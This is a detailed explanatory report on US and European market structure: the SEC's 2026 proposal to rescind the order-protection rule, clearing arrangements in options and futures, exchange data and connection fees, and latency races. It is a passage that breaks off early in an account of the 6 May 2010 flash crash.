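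On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 611 and Rule 610(e), as Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Regulation NMS Rules 611 and 610(e)* (2026) reported. Rule 610(e) discourages exchanges from displaying a bid equal to or above another exchange's offer. Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule* quotes Atkins, the commissioner who dissented in 2005, calling Rule 611 "a grave misstep".

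The SEC argues that the rule has served its purpose. In 2005 exchanges were poorly connected, and investors couldn't easily tell whether they had received the best price. Fast routing software is now widely available, and without the rule brokers would still owe their customers a legal duty of best execution. The SEC also believes that the rule keeps unnecessary exchanges in business, makes trading more complex, and forces large investors to reveal their plans through small trades on many exchanges.

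The rule was also supposed to encourage traders to display their orders, but traders have increasingly hidden them. At the median exchange, hidden orders accounted for 16.0 percent of share trading in early 2015 and 30.7 percent in the second quarter of 2025.

To estimate how often investors would get worse prices without the rule, SEC staff studied trades the rule doesn't cover. These were trades outside regular hours and trades made at a worse price than an available "odd lot", an order too small to qualify for protection. The odd-lot study covered shares priced at $100 or more in the last quarter of 2025.

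| Trades | Does Rule 611 apply? | Share at a worse price than the best displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Company shares, regular hours | Yes | 0.3% |
| Company shares, before the market opens | No | 0.5% |
| Company shares, after the market closes | No | 0.4% |
| Odd-lot price available, trade on an exchange | No | 1% to 5% |
| Odd-lot price available, trade off exchange | No | 11% to 19% |

The out-of-hours figures may understate the rate without the rule. Joe Mecane of the trading firm Citadel Securities told an SEC roundtable that his firm acts at those hours as if the rule applied. The odd-lot figures may overstate the rate, because many off-exchange systems take their prices from the official best quote and ignore odd lots. The likely rate therefore lies within a wide range.

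Ignoring better prices cost an average of 0.32 to 0.84 basis points across all the off-exchange trades in the odd-lot study, or 32 to 84 cents on a $10,000 trade. Even the top of that range looks small next to the spread, which costs investors more than $6 on such a trade.

Most small investors would probably notice little. Their brokers usually send orders to wholesalers, dealers who fill them from their own inventory and compete on average price. One study the SEC cites found that wholesalers beat the best displayed price on 84 percent of the trades they filled entirely themselves. The SEC concedes that some larger retail orders could get worse prices and that traders might display fewer orders, especially in small companies, for which the evidence on fragmentation is already worst.

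The measurable savings are modest. The SEC estimates that 305 trading venues and dealers would each save about $31,000 a year in compliance work, and 213 brokers with routing software about $13,000 each, for a total of roughly $12 million a year. Simpler systems would save each exchange a further $319,000 to $637,000 a year if both rules were abolished. Brokers, however, might spend up to $6.9 million once to revise their best-execution policies. The case for abolition rests mainly on how much large investors would gain and how much trading would leave the exchanges, neither of which the SEC could estimate.

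Before it drafted the proposal, the SEC had held roundtables in September and December 2025 and invited comments. Many responses criticised the rule, but some defended it, including a letter from Haoxiang Zhu, a finance professor at MIT. The Healthy Markets Association, an investor group, agreed that the rule harms large investors but suggested changing it instead of scrapping it.

Mecane estimated that the industry spends about $375 million a year on connections, data and regulatory fees at small stock and options venues, and he doubted that abolishing the order-protection rule would reduce that cost by much. Firms have already connected to these venues, and a broker that disconnected might struggle to show that it was still seeking the best price. If he is right, the small exchanges would survive and abolition would not simplify the market as promised.

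The SEC also considered milder reforms. One would protect an exchange's prices only if the exchange handled more than a certain share of trading. This would end the advantage a new exchange gets from its first day but keep the rule where most trading happens. Another would exempt large trades. Mahoney would go further than the SEC and let each company decide whether its shares trade on one exchange or many. That would address the problem of small shares more directly than abolishing Rule 611, because abolishing the rule would leave every exchange free to trade every share.

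The proposal was open for comment for 60 days after its publication in mid-June. In a late-October investment newsletter, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, Gayed (2026) reported that a senior SEC official expected the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027. The rule was still in force in December 2026.

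## Shared clearing for options, separate clearing for futures

Rule 611 links US stock exchanges at the moment of a trade. Traders in options and futures also need exchanges to be linked when they close a position, which may be months after they opened it. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something, typically 100 shares in one company, at a fixed price until a set date. In the United States, a trader can open an option position on one exchange and close it on another, but she must close a futures position on the exchange where she opened it. Several exchanges compete for trading in the same options, while a single exchange handles almost all the trading in each major financial futures contract.

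### What a clearing house does

Options and futures markets differ in how they clear trades. A clearing house guarantees that both sides of a trade are paid. The Department of Justice's *Review of the Regulatory Structure Associated With Financial Institutions* (2008), a set of comments sent to the US Treasury, describes the steps. Once two traders agree on a price, the clearing house becomes the seller to the buyer and the buyer to the seller, so neither has to worry that the other will go bankrupt. It offsets each member firm's purchases and sales of the same contract, leaving only the difference. To protect itself, it takes a deposit, called margin, and at least once a day it revalues every futures position and collects from those who have lost money. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's (CME) clearing division held more than $46 billion in margin in 2005.

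A trader can close her position with anyone, provided the same clearing house handles both trades and treats the two contracts as identical. US options meet both conditions. Every US options exchange clears through the Options Clearing Corporation (OCC), which the exchanges own jointly. The EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), notes in its *Risk Assessment on the temporary exclusion of exchange traded derivatives* (2016) that OCC also issues share options and writes their terms, so the contracts are identical across exchanges.

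A US futures exchange decides where its contracts clear and whether the clearing house may treat them as interchangeable with a rival exchange's identical contracts.

### One position in each system

Suppose a fund buys 100 contracts on exchange A and later finds a better price for selling them on B, a newer rival.

| Step | Options, one clearing house | Futures, two clearing houses |
|---|---|---|
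| Buys 100 on A | OCC records 100 bought | A's clearing house records 100 bought |
| Sells 100 on B | OCC records zero | A's still records 100 bought, B's records 100 sold |
| Afterwards | The position is closed | Both positions stay open, with margin due on each |

If margin is $1,000 a futures contract, the fund now has $200,000 tied up in two positions that cancel out. If the price then rises by $500 a contract, it receives $50,000 from one clearing house and owes $50,000 to the other. To close the positions, it has to trade again on both exchanges or wait until the contracts expire.

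Suppose a new exchange, B, offers a price $5 a contract better than the established exchange, A, but has so few customers that closing the position there later would cost $20 a contract more. An options trader can buy on B, save the $5 and sell on A. A futures trader would have to sell on B too and would lose $15 overall, so she stays with A. With shared clearing, a new exchange can win one trade at a time, whereas with separate clearing it has to persuade traders that enough others will still be there when they want to close their positions. Futures traders' open positions tie them to the established exchange, much as stored conversations might tie a user to one AI model.

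Exchanges can also agree to a weaker link, the margin offset, in which each clearing house keeps its own positions but requires a smaller deposit from a customer who holds an opposite position elsewhere. When the Chicago Board of Trade (CBOT) moved its clearing to CME in 2003, the combined pool cut members' margin by at least $1 billion, according to CME and CBOT.

### The options exchanges start to compete

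Shared clearing did not by itself produce competition. OCC dates from 1973, and in 1975 the SEC directed it to clear for a second exchange. In 1990 the SEC allowed any exchange to list share options that already traded on another. Yet for most of the 1990s many of the busiest options traded on only one exchange. According to the Department of Justice, the four options exchanges then operating had an understanding not to list each other's products.

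Investigations by the department and the SEC became public in the summer of 1999, and in August the exchanges began to list each other's options. *The Behavior of Bid-Ask Spreads and Volume in Options Markets* (de Fontnouvelle, Fishe and Harris, 2003) found that 37 percent of option volume had moved from one exchange to several by the end of September. *How New Entry in Options Markets Affected Market Making and Trading Costs* (de Fontnouvelle, Fishe and Harris, 2005) reports that this shift put most volume in options listed on more than one exchange.

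On 11 September 2000 the department filed an antitrust complaint against the exchanges, which settled it through a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. The SEC issued its own order the same day. The exchanges had already been competing for a year, so the threat of prosecution probably did more than the decree to bring about competition.

De Fontnouvelle and colleagues measured both the spread that dealers quoted and the effective spread, which reflects the prices traders actually got. Both fell significantly after an option began trading on a second exchange, and they generally stayed lower a year later. The Department of Justice, citing the study, put the fall at 30 to 40 percent within six months. Competition between exchanges is the likelier cause, because De Fontnouvelle and colleagues tested and rejected the alternative explanation that dealers were handling more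 trades, which lowered their fixed cost per trade.

The International Securities Exchange opened in 2000 and was the largest US venue for share options by April 2003. Monthly options volume in 2007 was more than four times its mid-1999 level. By 2006 there were six options exchanges, none with more than a third of the trading, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index was between 1,667 and 3,333. ESMA counted 13 exchanges in 2016.

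Some of the later fall in spreads had other causes. Regulators linked the options exchanges to each other, changed order-handling rules, and moved prices from fractions of a dollar to decimals.

### Three failed entries into futures

In futures the comparable index was close to 10,000. The Department of Justice reported that one exchange had virtually all the liquidity in every significant US financial futures contract, and that CME's share of the ten-year Treasury note future was essentially 100 percent. Its account of three attempts to change this shows what the incumbents could do because they controlled clearing.

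BrokerTec, a joint venture of large investment banks formed in 2000, listed futures on US government bonds in competition with CBOT. Its clearing company gave members a margin offset for positions they held at CBOT. BrokerTec asked for the same in return and got no answer, so its customers paid full margin on one side. It never won a meaningful market share and shut down in 2003.

Eurex, the Frankfurt exchange that had taken Bund futures trading from London, came next. It announced a competing US exchange after CBOT decided in January 2003 to replace the electronic trading system that Eurex supplied. Its most promising route was through CBOT's clearing house, a separate company that wanted to clear for several exchanges and was free to treat Eurex's contracts as interchangeable with CBOT's. CBOT demanded an exclusive agreement with the clearing house and, when it didn't get one, signed with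 CME instead. The new agreement gave CBOT sole authority over whether its contracts could be offset against those of other exchanges. A CBOT rule required members to move their open positions to CME's clearing house. The CFTC, the US futures regulator, received the rule on 2 July 2003 and announced its approval on 15 July.

Eurex's US exchange opened in February 2004 without the link. CBOT had already announced fee cuts of 54 percent for members and 20 percent for non-members, and it later waived members' fees for six months. Eurex paid dealers to post prices and reached about 5 percent of the market. By mid-2005 it had given up on Treasury futures, and CBOT then raised its fees for non-members by 50 percent.

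In March 2004 LIFFE, a London exchange that was by then part of Euronext, launched a copy of CME's Eurodollar future, a contract on the interest rate for dollars deposited outside the United States. Customers moved positions to LIFFE by having two firms close a position at CME and open an identical one in London at the same moment. By June they had moved a large number of contracts this way. In July CME banned such trades as "fictitious", effective immediately. LIFFE complained to the CFTC, but had almost no Eurodollar positions left by early 2005. The CFTC had still not ruled on the merits by early 2008.

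Customers benefited substantially while the contest lasted. Spreads on CME's electronic system fell by about 30 percent in seven months. The electronic share of CME's Eurodollar trading rose from 9.6 percent in January 2004 to 75 percent in November, which may explain much of the drop in spreads. CME raised its fees in August 2005.

### The merger and the 2008 dispute

CME bought CBOT in 2007. The Department of Justice investigated the merger and closed the case that June, although the two exchanges accounted for most US trading in financial futures. Their products seldom competed directly, and neither exchange seemed likely to launch a rival to the other's. Each was already the only place to trade its own contracts, so the merger removed little competition that traders could have noticed.

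The investigation apparently left the department more worried about clearing than about the merger. In its comments of January 2008 it recommended that the Treasury review exchange control of clearing, and it answered three arguments for the existing system:

- Exchanges need protection from copies if they are to invent new contracts. The department replied that competition also pushes firms to innovate.
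- Several exchanges would split liquidity. Trading had increased when Eurex and LIFFE entered, as it had in options.
- One clearing house per exchange makes it easier to see a customer's total risk. OCC had protected investors from defaults without exchange control.

In a reply reproduced by Finextra in *CME hits back at DoJ clearing proposal*, CME argued that the lack of interchangeable contracts had not harmed innovation and that fees were almost insignificant compared with the value of the service. The point about fees is fair, but the department had argued that the spread costs traders far more than the fees do, and it was the spread that fell when LIFFE arrived.

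The department had published its comments during a financial crisis. Walter Lukken, the CFTC's acting chairman, expressed confidence in the clearing houses, "especially during these turbulent times" (Mondo Visione, *CFTC Acting Chairman Lukken Comments On DOJ Letter*, 2008). The Futures Industry Association, whose members include the brokers who pay for clearing, supported a review (FIA, 2008). On 8 February the Department of Justice (2008) said it had asked for a careful review that might make entry easier. Regulators left exchange control of clearing in place.

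### FMX, 2024 to 2025

The latest entrant, the FMX Futures Exchange, tried to overcome this problem with margin offsets. BGC, a brokerage group, opened it on 24 September 2024 with ten large banks and trading firms (Markets Media, *BGC Group Opens FMX Futures Exchange*, 2024). Its first product was a future on SOFR, the rate for borrowing dollars overnight against US government bonds. FMX clears through LCH SwapClear in London (Finance Magnates, *FMX Futures Exchange Gains CFTC Approval for US Treasury and SOFR Futures*). SwapClear already holds many banks' interest-rate swaps, private contracts that carry similar risks, so a bank with swaps there can post less margin on its futures.

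FMX's three-month SOFR contracts started slowly, with only 1,807 open in November 2024. *Clearing bottlenecks blamed for muted volumes at FMX*, an article on Risk.net, attributed this to limited clearing options, restrictions on non-US users and volatile markets. Trading then grew from $133 billion of contracts in the first quarter of 2025 to $750 billion in the third, according to Clarus' *Derivatives innovation*. FMX's futures on Treasury notes, launched in May, traded only $80 million in the third quarter.

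FMX had 0.65 percent of SOFR futures trading in December 2025, the latest month covered by Clarus' *2025 rates ETD exchange and CCP competition*. CME had about 12.6 million SOFR futures open that month, based on figures in its *SOFR Market Overview Report* (2025).

| Entrant | Product | Opened | Could customers close positions at the incumbent? | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Securities Exchange | Share options | 2000 | Yes | Largest by April 2003 |
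| Eurex US | Treasury futures | 2004 | No | About 5% |
| LIFFE | Eurodollar futures | 2004 | Only by paired trades, until July 2004 | Almost none by early 2005 |
| FMX | SOFR futures | 2024 | No | 0.65% in December 2025 |

FMX had been open for only 15 months and may still grow, but its record so far suggests that cheaper margin is a poor substitute for letting customers move their positions.

### Europe's open-access rule

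The European Union tried to open derivatives clearing to competing exchanges by law. The Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR), adopted in 2014, gave an exchange the right to clear its trades at any clearing house it chose (Article 35) and gave a clearing house the right to serve any exchange (Article 36). Both rights covered exchange-traded derivatives, including futures and listed options. The law was aimed at a concentrated market, in which Eurex handled more than 70 percent of EU exchange trading in equity derivatives by value in 2014 and ICE Futures handled about 80 percent in bond derivatives.

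This was a fair-access rule, and it required less than OCC provides. A clearing house could refuse an exchange that brought risks it couldn't manage. It could also decline to net contracts from different exchanges if they were not close enough in law or in price. ESMA's assessment gives an example of access without netting. ICE's Dutch clearing house cleared for a small exchange called TOM, but it did not net positions opened on TOM against positions on ICE's own exchange. Traders on TOM had the clearing house's guarantee, but they could close their positions only on TOM.

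Article 36 was also weak because national regulators had to refuse any request that required a link between clearing houses unless everyone involved agreed to it. Without a link, members of different clearing houses can't trade with each other, even on the same exchange.

Regulators spent years deciding whether the rule should apply to these derivatives at all.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2016 | The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the financial system, finds no clear case for or against a temporary exemption |
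| April 2016 | ESMA concludes that the existing safeguards are enough |
| September 2017 | The European Commission agrees with ESMA |
| January 2018 | MiFIR takes effect, but national regulators may exempt exchanges and clearing houses until July 2020 |
| December 2020 | EU lawmakers extend the exemptions to July 2021 |
| July 2021 | Lawmakers plan a further extension to 2023, and ESMA asks national regulators not to prioritise enforcement |
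| November 2021 | The Commission proposes repeal |
| February 2024 | The EU removes exchange-traded derivatives from the rule |

In its *Supervisory approach on the MiFIR open access provisions for exchange traded derivatives* (2021), ESMA acknowledged that no regulator could suspend a law in force, but in effect asked regulators not to enforce this one until lawmakers had finished their work on it.

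The Commission pushed hard for open access when the law was written, as Regulation Tomorrow's *10 things to know about the European Commission's MiFIR review proposal* (2021) observed. By 2021 it had adopted the exchanges' main argument, reasoning in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)727* (2021) that an exchange has less incentive to launch a new contract if competitors can offer it without paying the upfront cost. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/791* (2024) gives the same reason for the repeal. Britain, which kept MiFIR when it left the EU, has also dropped the duty for these derivatives.

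The investment argument has some force, because an exchange that pays for failed launches out of a few successes would have less to spend if rivals could share the successes. But the argument is weak for old contracts, whose launch costs were recovered long ago, and the law could have protected new contracts for a few years and required open access to the rest. Rivals can also copy a contract without open access, as Frankfurt's exchange did with LIFFE's Bund future.

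The exchanges' federation, FESE (2021), also argued that separating trading from clearing would shift business to dealers and raise costs for smaller customers. It presented the rule as something the United Kingdom and the London Stock Exchange had wanted, an argument that became more persuasive after Britain left the EU.

The stability argument was more evenly balanced. Open access might draw all clearing in a product to one clearing house, whose failure would then stop the whole market. Several unconnected clearing houses would be safer in that respect, but customers would have to post margin at each. Linking them would reduce the margin required but add the risk that trouble at one spreads to the others. The ESRB (2016) was most concerned about those links and noted that the EU had no common procedure for a failing clearing house. Neither it nor ESMA had data to measure these effects,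 because no access agreement under the rule existed yet.

The American solution also has a single point of failure, OCC, which US authorities designated as systemically important in 2012. Shared clearing made options trading competitive by putting the monopoly in clearing, where the SEC supervises it and the exchanges own it together. ESMA took OCC as evidence that one clearing house can serve many exchanges without unmanageable risk, but warned that European clearing houses differ from OCC because exchanges or their users own them for profit.

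### How much of the difference is due to clearing

Option spreads fell in 1999, when exchanges started to list each other's options. OCC cleared every option both before and after, so the fall shows the effect of competition when clearing is already shared. It doesn't show how options would have fared without shared clearing, although the entries into futures markets, where clearing is separate, give some idea.

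Those entries differ from the options market in other ways. The SEC has a 1975 mandate to build a national market system, which it applies to listed options as well as shares. The CFTC had a weaker instruction, to help link clearing houses, and concluded in 2002 that the law neither prevented nor required shared clearing. Besides shared clearing, the options exchanges gained links for routing orders to the best price.

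The products matter too. A dealer can work out a reasonable price for an option from the share price and hedge by trading the share, so she can quote on a new exchange before it has many customers. Trading in a benchmark future often sets the market price, so a new exchange probably has more trouble getting started with futures. CBOT also cut its fees before Eurex's new exchange opened, whereas LIFFE had waited months to respond to competition in Bund futures. Deep fee cuts might have defeated Eurex even if its customers could have closed their positions at CBOT.

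The Bund also moved between exchanges that cleared separately, so separate clearing is no absolute barrier to an entrant with committed customers.

The best evidence that the link matters is that incumbents acted to avoid it. CBOT moved all its open positions to another exchange's clearing house within a year of learning that its old one might serve a rival, and CME banned transfers within weeks of the first large ones. Neither step would have been worth taking if movable positions made little difference. The size of the difference is unknown because no major futures market has had to operate with an enforced right to shared clearing. Europe passed a law that would have created this right, but exempted the exchanges it was meant to open and then repealed it.

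## Equal access to exchange data and fast connections

Europe's open-access rule for derivatives never really took effect, but US share trading has had a working fair-access duty for decades. Competition has pushed what exchanges charge for a trade close to zero, and they now earn much of their money from detailed market data and fast connections. They must sell these on fair terms, but no competitor can supply an exchange's data or a fast connection to its computers.

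### Who can be refused

According to the SEC's summary of the Securities Exchange Act, an exchange must charge reasonable fees and divide them fairly among its users. Its rules must not permit unfair discrimination or restrict competition more than the law's purposes require. It must admit any broker or dealer as a member, with limited exceptions, and file rule changes with the SEC.

Under the Act's exceptions, an exchange must turn away a firm that has not registered as a broker or dealer. It may refuse one whose finances, systems or staff fall short of its standards, one that regulators have barred, or one whose past misconduct is likely to recur. It must tell the applicant the specific grounds and hear its reply, and the applicant can appeal to the SEC. All these grounds concern the applicant's fitness, so an exchange can't lawfully refuse a broker just because it competes with the exchange's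 best customers.

Investors who aren't members of an exchange trade through a broker who is. Rule 610(a) bars exchanges from setting unfairly discriminatory terms for people who access quotes through a member.

The fair-access duty is much weaker off the exchanges. Private matching platforms, legally called alternative trading systems, fall under Regulation ATS. A platform must provide fair access only in shares where it handled at least 5 percent of average daily volume in four of the previous six months. It must then set written standards for granting access, apply them fairly, and record each refusal and the reason for it. Platforms below that threshold can choose their customers, and some admit no brokers. In November 2025, only one platform reported that the fair-access requirement applied to it. Wholesalers, the dealers who fill most small investors' orders, have no such duty at any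 size. About half of all share trading takes place off exchanges, so fair-access law leaves a large part of the market uncovered.

The SEC suggests that fair-access requirements, along with limits on treating groups of customers differently, may restrict innovation on exchanges more than the order-protection rule does. An exchange must satisfy the regulator that a new way of matching orders is fair to everyone, while a small platform can try one on the customers it prefers.

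### The cap on the fee for reaching a price

Under the SEC's cap of 0.3 cents a share, a buyer who takes 100 shares from a displayed offer pays the exchange at most 30 cents. The exchange typically pays much of that fee as a rebate to the trader whose waiting order supplied the shares.

Stock exchanges keep very little from each trade. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, estimated from 2015 accounts and fee schedules that exchanges kept an average of 0.01 cents a share from each side of a trade. On 100 shares at $100 each, that is one cent from the buyer and one from the seller. Most exchanges paid their highest-volume customers slightly more in rebates than they collected from them in fees, so customers with equal access did not pay equal prices.

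In 2024 the SEC voted to cut the cap to 0.1 cents. Cboe and others sued, and a federal appeals court rejected their challenge in October 2025. The lower cap has not taken effect. The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) postponed it by another year, to November 2027, because firms were busy with other changes. The SEC issued the order on the same day it proposed to abolish the order-protection rule. TradeInformer's *SEC extends NMS relief to November 2027, proposes scrapping trade-through rule* reported that the SEC's chairman had also told staff to review the cap by the end of 2026.

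The future of the cap depends partly on the order-protection rule. If brokers no longer had to respect every exchange's best price, they could avoid an exchange that charged too much. The case for a cap would then weaken but not disappear, because a broker who owes clients the best available result may still need to trade there. A lower cap would probably take more from the traders who receive rebates than from the exchanges, which keep little of the fee.

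### Where exchanges earn their money

Exchanges sell firms that trade quickly a data feed showing every order waiting on that exchange, and a fast connection to it. The connection is often combined with colocation, the right to keep a computer in the same building as the exchange's own. Budish and colleagues pieced together what the three largest US exchange groups, including BATS (now part of Cboe), earned from these products in 2015, the year with the best records.

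| Revenue in 2015, millions of dollars | BATS | Nasdaq | NYSE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market data | 114 | 222 to 267 | 219 to 242 | 555 to 623 |
| Connections and colocation | 64 | 121 to 139 | 252 to 282 | 437 to 485 |
| Less income from the shared price feed | | | | 317 |
| Total from the exchanges' own data and connections | | | | 675 to 791 |

This was several times what the groups earned from trading fees. Nasdaq's revenue from connections grew 16 percent a year between 2006 and 2017, and its revenue from its own data grew 11 percent a year. Budish and colleagues estimate the 2022 total at $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion, assuming 10 percent annual growth after 2015. By contrast, the shared feed that combines every exchange's best prices brought the exchanges a little over $300 million in 2024, about the same as in 2015.

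The SEC estimates that a broker connected to all 17 exchanges pays about $5.7 million a year, made up of $2.6 million for connections and $1.6 million for each of two uses of the data. Eighteen brokers were connected to every exchange in January 2026, so at that rate they would pay about $100 million a year in total, less than a tenth of the 2022 projection. The rest would have to come from colocation and extra connections, which the estimate leaves out, and from the many customers who buy data without connecting to every exchange. The projection may also be too high.

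The shared feed is much cheaper, but it arrives later and leaves out the orders behind each exchange's best price. For use in trading software, the shared feed for NYSE-listed shares costs $2,000 a month and the NYSE's own full data costs $22,400. The shared feed is enough for many small investors, but usually not for a firm whose software decides where to send large orders.

### Why competition lowers one price and not the other

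An order to buy or sell at a stated price can wait on only one exchange at a time. Exchanges compete hard for these orders because other traders come to trade against them, which is why exchanges pay the rebates. A broker who wants to reach all the waiting orders has to connect to every exchange. In the earlier example of buying 1,000 shares, the cheapest shares were spread across exchanges A and B, so a better connection to A could not have replaced a connection to B.

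Using several exchanges, known as multi-homing, can weaken the hold of a dominant exchange. But a broker who must use every exchange cannot switch to a rival when one raises its fees, a situation economists call a competitive bottleneck. Even 24X, an exchange with 0.1 percent of trading in February 2026, charges for its data.

This power has limits. One study the SEC cites found that an exchange lost some of its share of trading after it raised its data fees, and another found that firms trade more on an exchange when they subscribe to its data.

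Budish and colleagues modeled how exchanges set their fees for trading and for fast connections. In the model, several exchanges trade the same share. Each first chooses a method for matching orders, then sets both fees. Trading firms decide which connections to buy, then trade repeatedly in steps of about a thousandth of a second. In each step, an investor may arrive who needs to trade immediately, one trader may learn privately that the share's value has changed, or everyone may learn of a change at the same time.

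Following US rules, the model assumes that a share bought on one exchange can be sold on any other, and that traders can see every exchange's prices and send an order to any of them at no cost beyond the trading fee. If two exchanges offer the same price and one charges more for trading, every investor uses the cheaper one, so the fee falls to zero. It can't fall below zero, because exchanges would then be paying people to trade, and firms would trade with themselves to collect the payments. Exchanges therefore don't compete away their income from connections through such payments.

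The fee for the fast connection depends on how exchanges handle orders when news arrives. Suppose a dealer is offering shares at $10.01 and public news makes them worth $10.05. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while other firms try to buy the shares first. Exchanges today process messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so the fastest firm wins. Only a fast connection to the exchange that holds the offer helps in this race, known as latency arbitrage, and only that exchange sells one.

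To see how much these losses widen the spread, suppose that of every 100 events, 80 are investors arriving to trade one share, 10 are private changes in value and 10 are public ones, and that each change is 5 cents. A dealer who always loses the race sets prices h cents above and below the share's value. He earns h cents from each investor and loses 5 − h cents on each change, so he breaks even when 80h = 20(5 − h). That makes h 1 cent and the spread 2 cents. If he lost nothing on public news, he would break even when 80h = 10(5 − h), and the spread would be about 1.1 cents.

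In this example, the winners of the races collect 40 cents per 100 events. The exchanges can't take all of it in connection fees, because a fast firm could threaten to buy a connection from only one exchange and draw trading there by offering better prices. Budish and colleagues show that with at least three exchanges and six fast firms, the exchanges together get less than 30 percent of that money, or under 12 cents. The fast firms keep the rest, though they may spend much of it on equipment to stay ahead of each other.

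In Budish and colleagues' model, share trading doesn't all move to one exchange, because traders can combine the exchanges into a "virtual single platform". The model doesn't explain each exchange's market share.

### How much the races cost

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured these races in UK shares using 2015 data from an exchange's record of all the messages it received. Ordinary price records show only successful trades and cancellations, but the message record also shows the attempts that came too late, so they could identify each race's losers.

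Races most often lasted between 5 and 15 millionths of a second. They accounted for about 20 percent of trading volume, and six firms won more than 80 percent of them. Budish and colleagues estimated the harm to liquidity at 17 to 33 percent, depending on how it is measured. That is less than the example's 44 percent fall in the spread, but still a substantial cost for every investor who trades.

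The data come from one country and are more than a decade old, and one of the researchers has long advocated changing how exchanges match orders. The pattern may be similar in the United States, where Budish and colleagues report that the head of a large high-speed trading firm counted seven firms at the front of the race.

### Equal terms and unequal speed

Fair-access law limits what an exchange can do with its monopoly. Without it, an exchange could auction its fastest line to a single firm, which would then win every race there. Budish and colleagues model this rule by requiring that at least two firms buy an exchange's connection before anyone can use it.

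Fast connections can still be expensive under the rule. Nasdaq at one time offered four levels of colocation, and the most expensive was about two millionths of a second faster than the cheapest, at roughly ten times the price. Any member could buy it on the same terms, but an advantage that small is worth paying for only if a firm competes in a great many races to trade first.

Brokers that don't connect directly to an exchange usually trade there through another broker. Of 1,071 brokers the SEC studied in January 2026, 858 had no direct connection to any exchange. The 18 connected to all 17 exchanges handled 59 percent of exchange trading by value. Brokers connected to only two exchanges sent 91 percent of their exchange orders through other brokers. This can save a small broker the expense of lines it would seldom use, but it leaves the broker dependent on larger competitors.

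The Investors Exchange (IEX) tried to reduce the value of speed with a "speed bump", which delays incoming messages by 350 millionths of a second. Signals take roughly 140 to 300 millionths of a second to travel between the New Jersey data centres that house the US exchanges, so IEX can learn of a price change elsewhere before a fast trader's order reaches its system. It can then adjust the price of waiting orders that customers have tied to the market price.

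IEX's delay protects dealers because IEX changes the prices of their orders without waiting. The delay doesn't protect a dealer who has to cancel an offer himself, because his cancellation and the fast trader's order both wait, and whichever arrived first still wins. This repricing applied at first mainly to hidden orders, and in 2020 the SEC let IEX extend it to a type of displayed order.

To qualify for order protection, an exchange's prices had to be available immediately. In 2005 the SEC had interpreted this as ruling out any deliberate delay, which would have left IEX's prices unprotected because IEX briefly delays orders. In June 2016 the SEC changed its interpretation to allow delays too short to impair fair and efficient access. IEX has remained one of the smaller exchanges.

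Budish and colleagues favour a more thorough remedy, frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for less than a thousandth of a second, process cancellations first and then match everything else at a single price, so arriving slightly earlier would bring no advantage. In their model, a single exchange that made this change would win all the trading and could charge for the improvement. If a second exchange copied it, trading fees would fall back to zero, and the exchanges would also lose their income from fast connections.

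Each exchange would therefore gain by adopting the auctions first if no other exchange followed, but all of them would lose if every exchange did. As long as exchanges expect rivals to copy them quickly, they can profitably keep the current design. Budish and colleagues suggest that the SEC could encourage adoption without ordering it, for instance by giving the first exchange to adopt the auctions a short period of exclusivity. The prediction that one such exchange would win the whole market is untested among large exchanges, and it depends on investors noticing and responding to small differences in price.

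### Whether to limit the fees or the number of exchanges

Exchanges face no cap on the fees they charge for their own data and connections, but they must file those fees with the SEC, which historically let most increases through. In November 2016, the SEC questioned whether firms in the NYSE's data centre had any real alternative to paying a proposed connection fee. In 2020, it stopped letting fee changes for the shared feed take effect before public comment and approval.

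In *Exchange Competition, Entry, and Welfare*, Cespa and Vives (2018) compare regulating these fees with regulating the number of exchanges. In their model, dealers who buy a connection can trade in two rounds, while others can trade only in the first. The connected dealers can carry more risk, so trading becomes cheaper for investors as their number grows. A monopoly exchange sells too few connections in order to keep the price high. Free entry leads to better liquidity than an unregulated monopoly and generally leaves market participants better off overall.

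Free entry can still produce too many or too few exchanges. A new exchange ignores the profit it takes from the others, which encourages too many to open. It also ignores the benefit to traders when connections become cheaper, which can leave too few. In a later summary for VoxEU, Cespa and Vives report that too many exchanges often open, but that too few do when a share's value is fairly stable and the cost of opening an exchange is moderate.

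If the regulator can control only fees, the best outcome in the model is a single exchange that charges just enough to cover its costs, because more exchanges would repeat the same fixed costs. Controlling fees works better than controlling entry when a monopolist would sell far fewer connections than investors need. When the shortfall is small, controlling entry can be better, because forcing the fee down would greatly reduce the exchange's profit and benefit traders little. Dealers who are committed to trading at all times also strengthen the case for controlling entry, because they already supply much of the liquidity and lose business when more dealers with connections compete with them.

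The model assumes low trading fees and a common best price across exchanges. A regulator who applied its policy conclusion and left only one exchange would remove the competition that lowered trading fees, and would then have to control those fees too.

Cespa and Vives also predicted that three US exchanges that had recently opened would push down the cost of connections and data. The SEC reports repeated fee increases since then. In 2019 IEX estimated that connections and one use of the data cost about $2.4 million a year for the three big exchange groups together. The SEC's updated figure is $2.9 million, but that 21 percent increase is smaller than the rise in consumer prices over those years. The five independent exchanges that the 2019 estimate left out now add another $1.3 million.

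The total fees for a broker that connects to every exchange have risen by about three quarters, mostly because there are more exchanges to pay. Competition may have restrained what each exchange charges, but it has not reduced the total. A fee cap that exempted small exchanges would not cover most of the increase.

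## The crash of 6 May 2010 and trading halts on linked exchanges

US stock exchanges are linked, so an order that one exchange can't fill can move to another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, these links also let orders bypass an exchange that was trying to slow a collapse in prices. Traders call that afternoon the flash crash because most prices fell and recovered within about 20 minutes. CFTC and SEC staff investigated jointly and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* in September 2010.

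### Twenty minutes in May

Investors were already nervous that day, partly because of Greece's debts. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 1.5 percent at 2 p.m., as Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chair, told the Senate. Half an hour later it was down about 2.5 percent. Buyers had also pulled back from the E-Mini, a future on the S&P 500 index of large US companies that trades only on CME in Chicago. Waiting buy orders there had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

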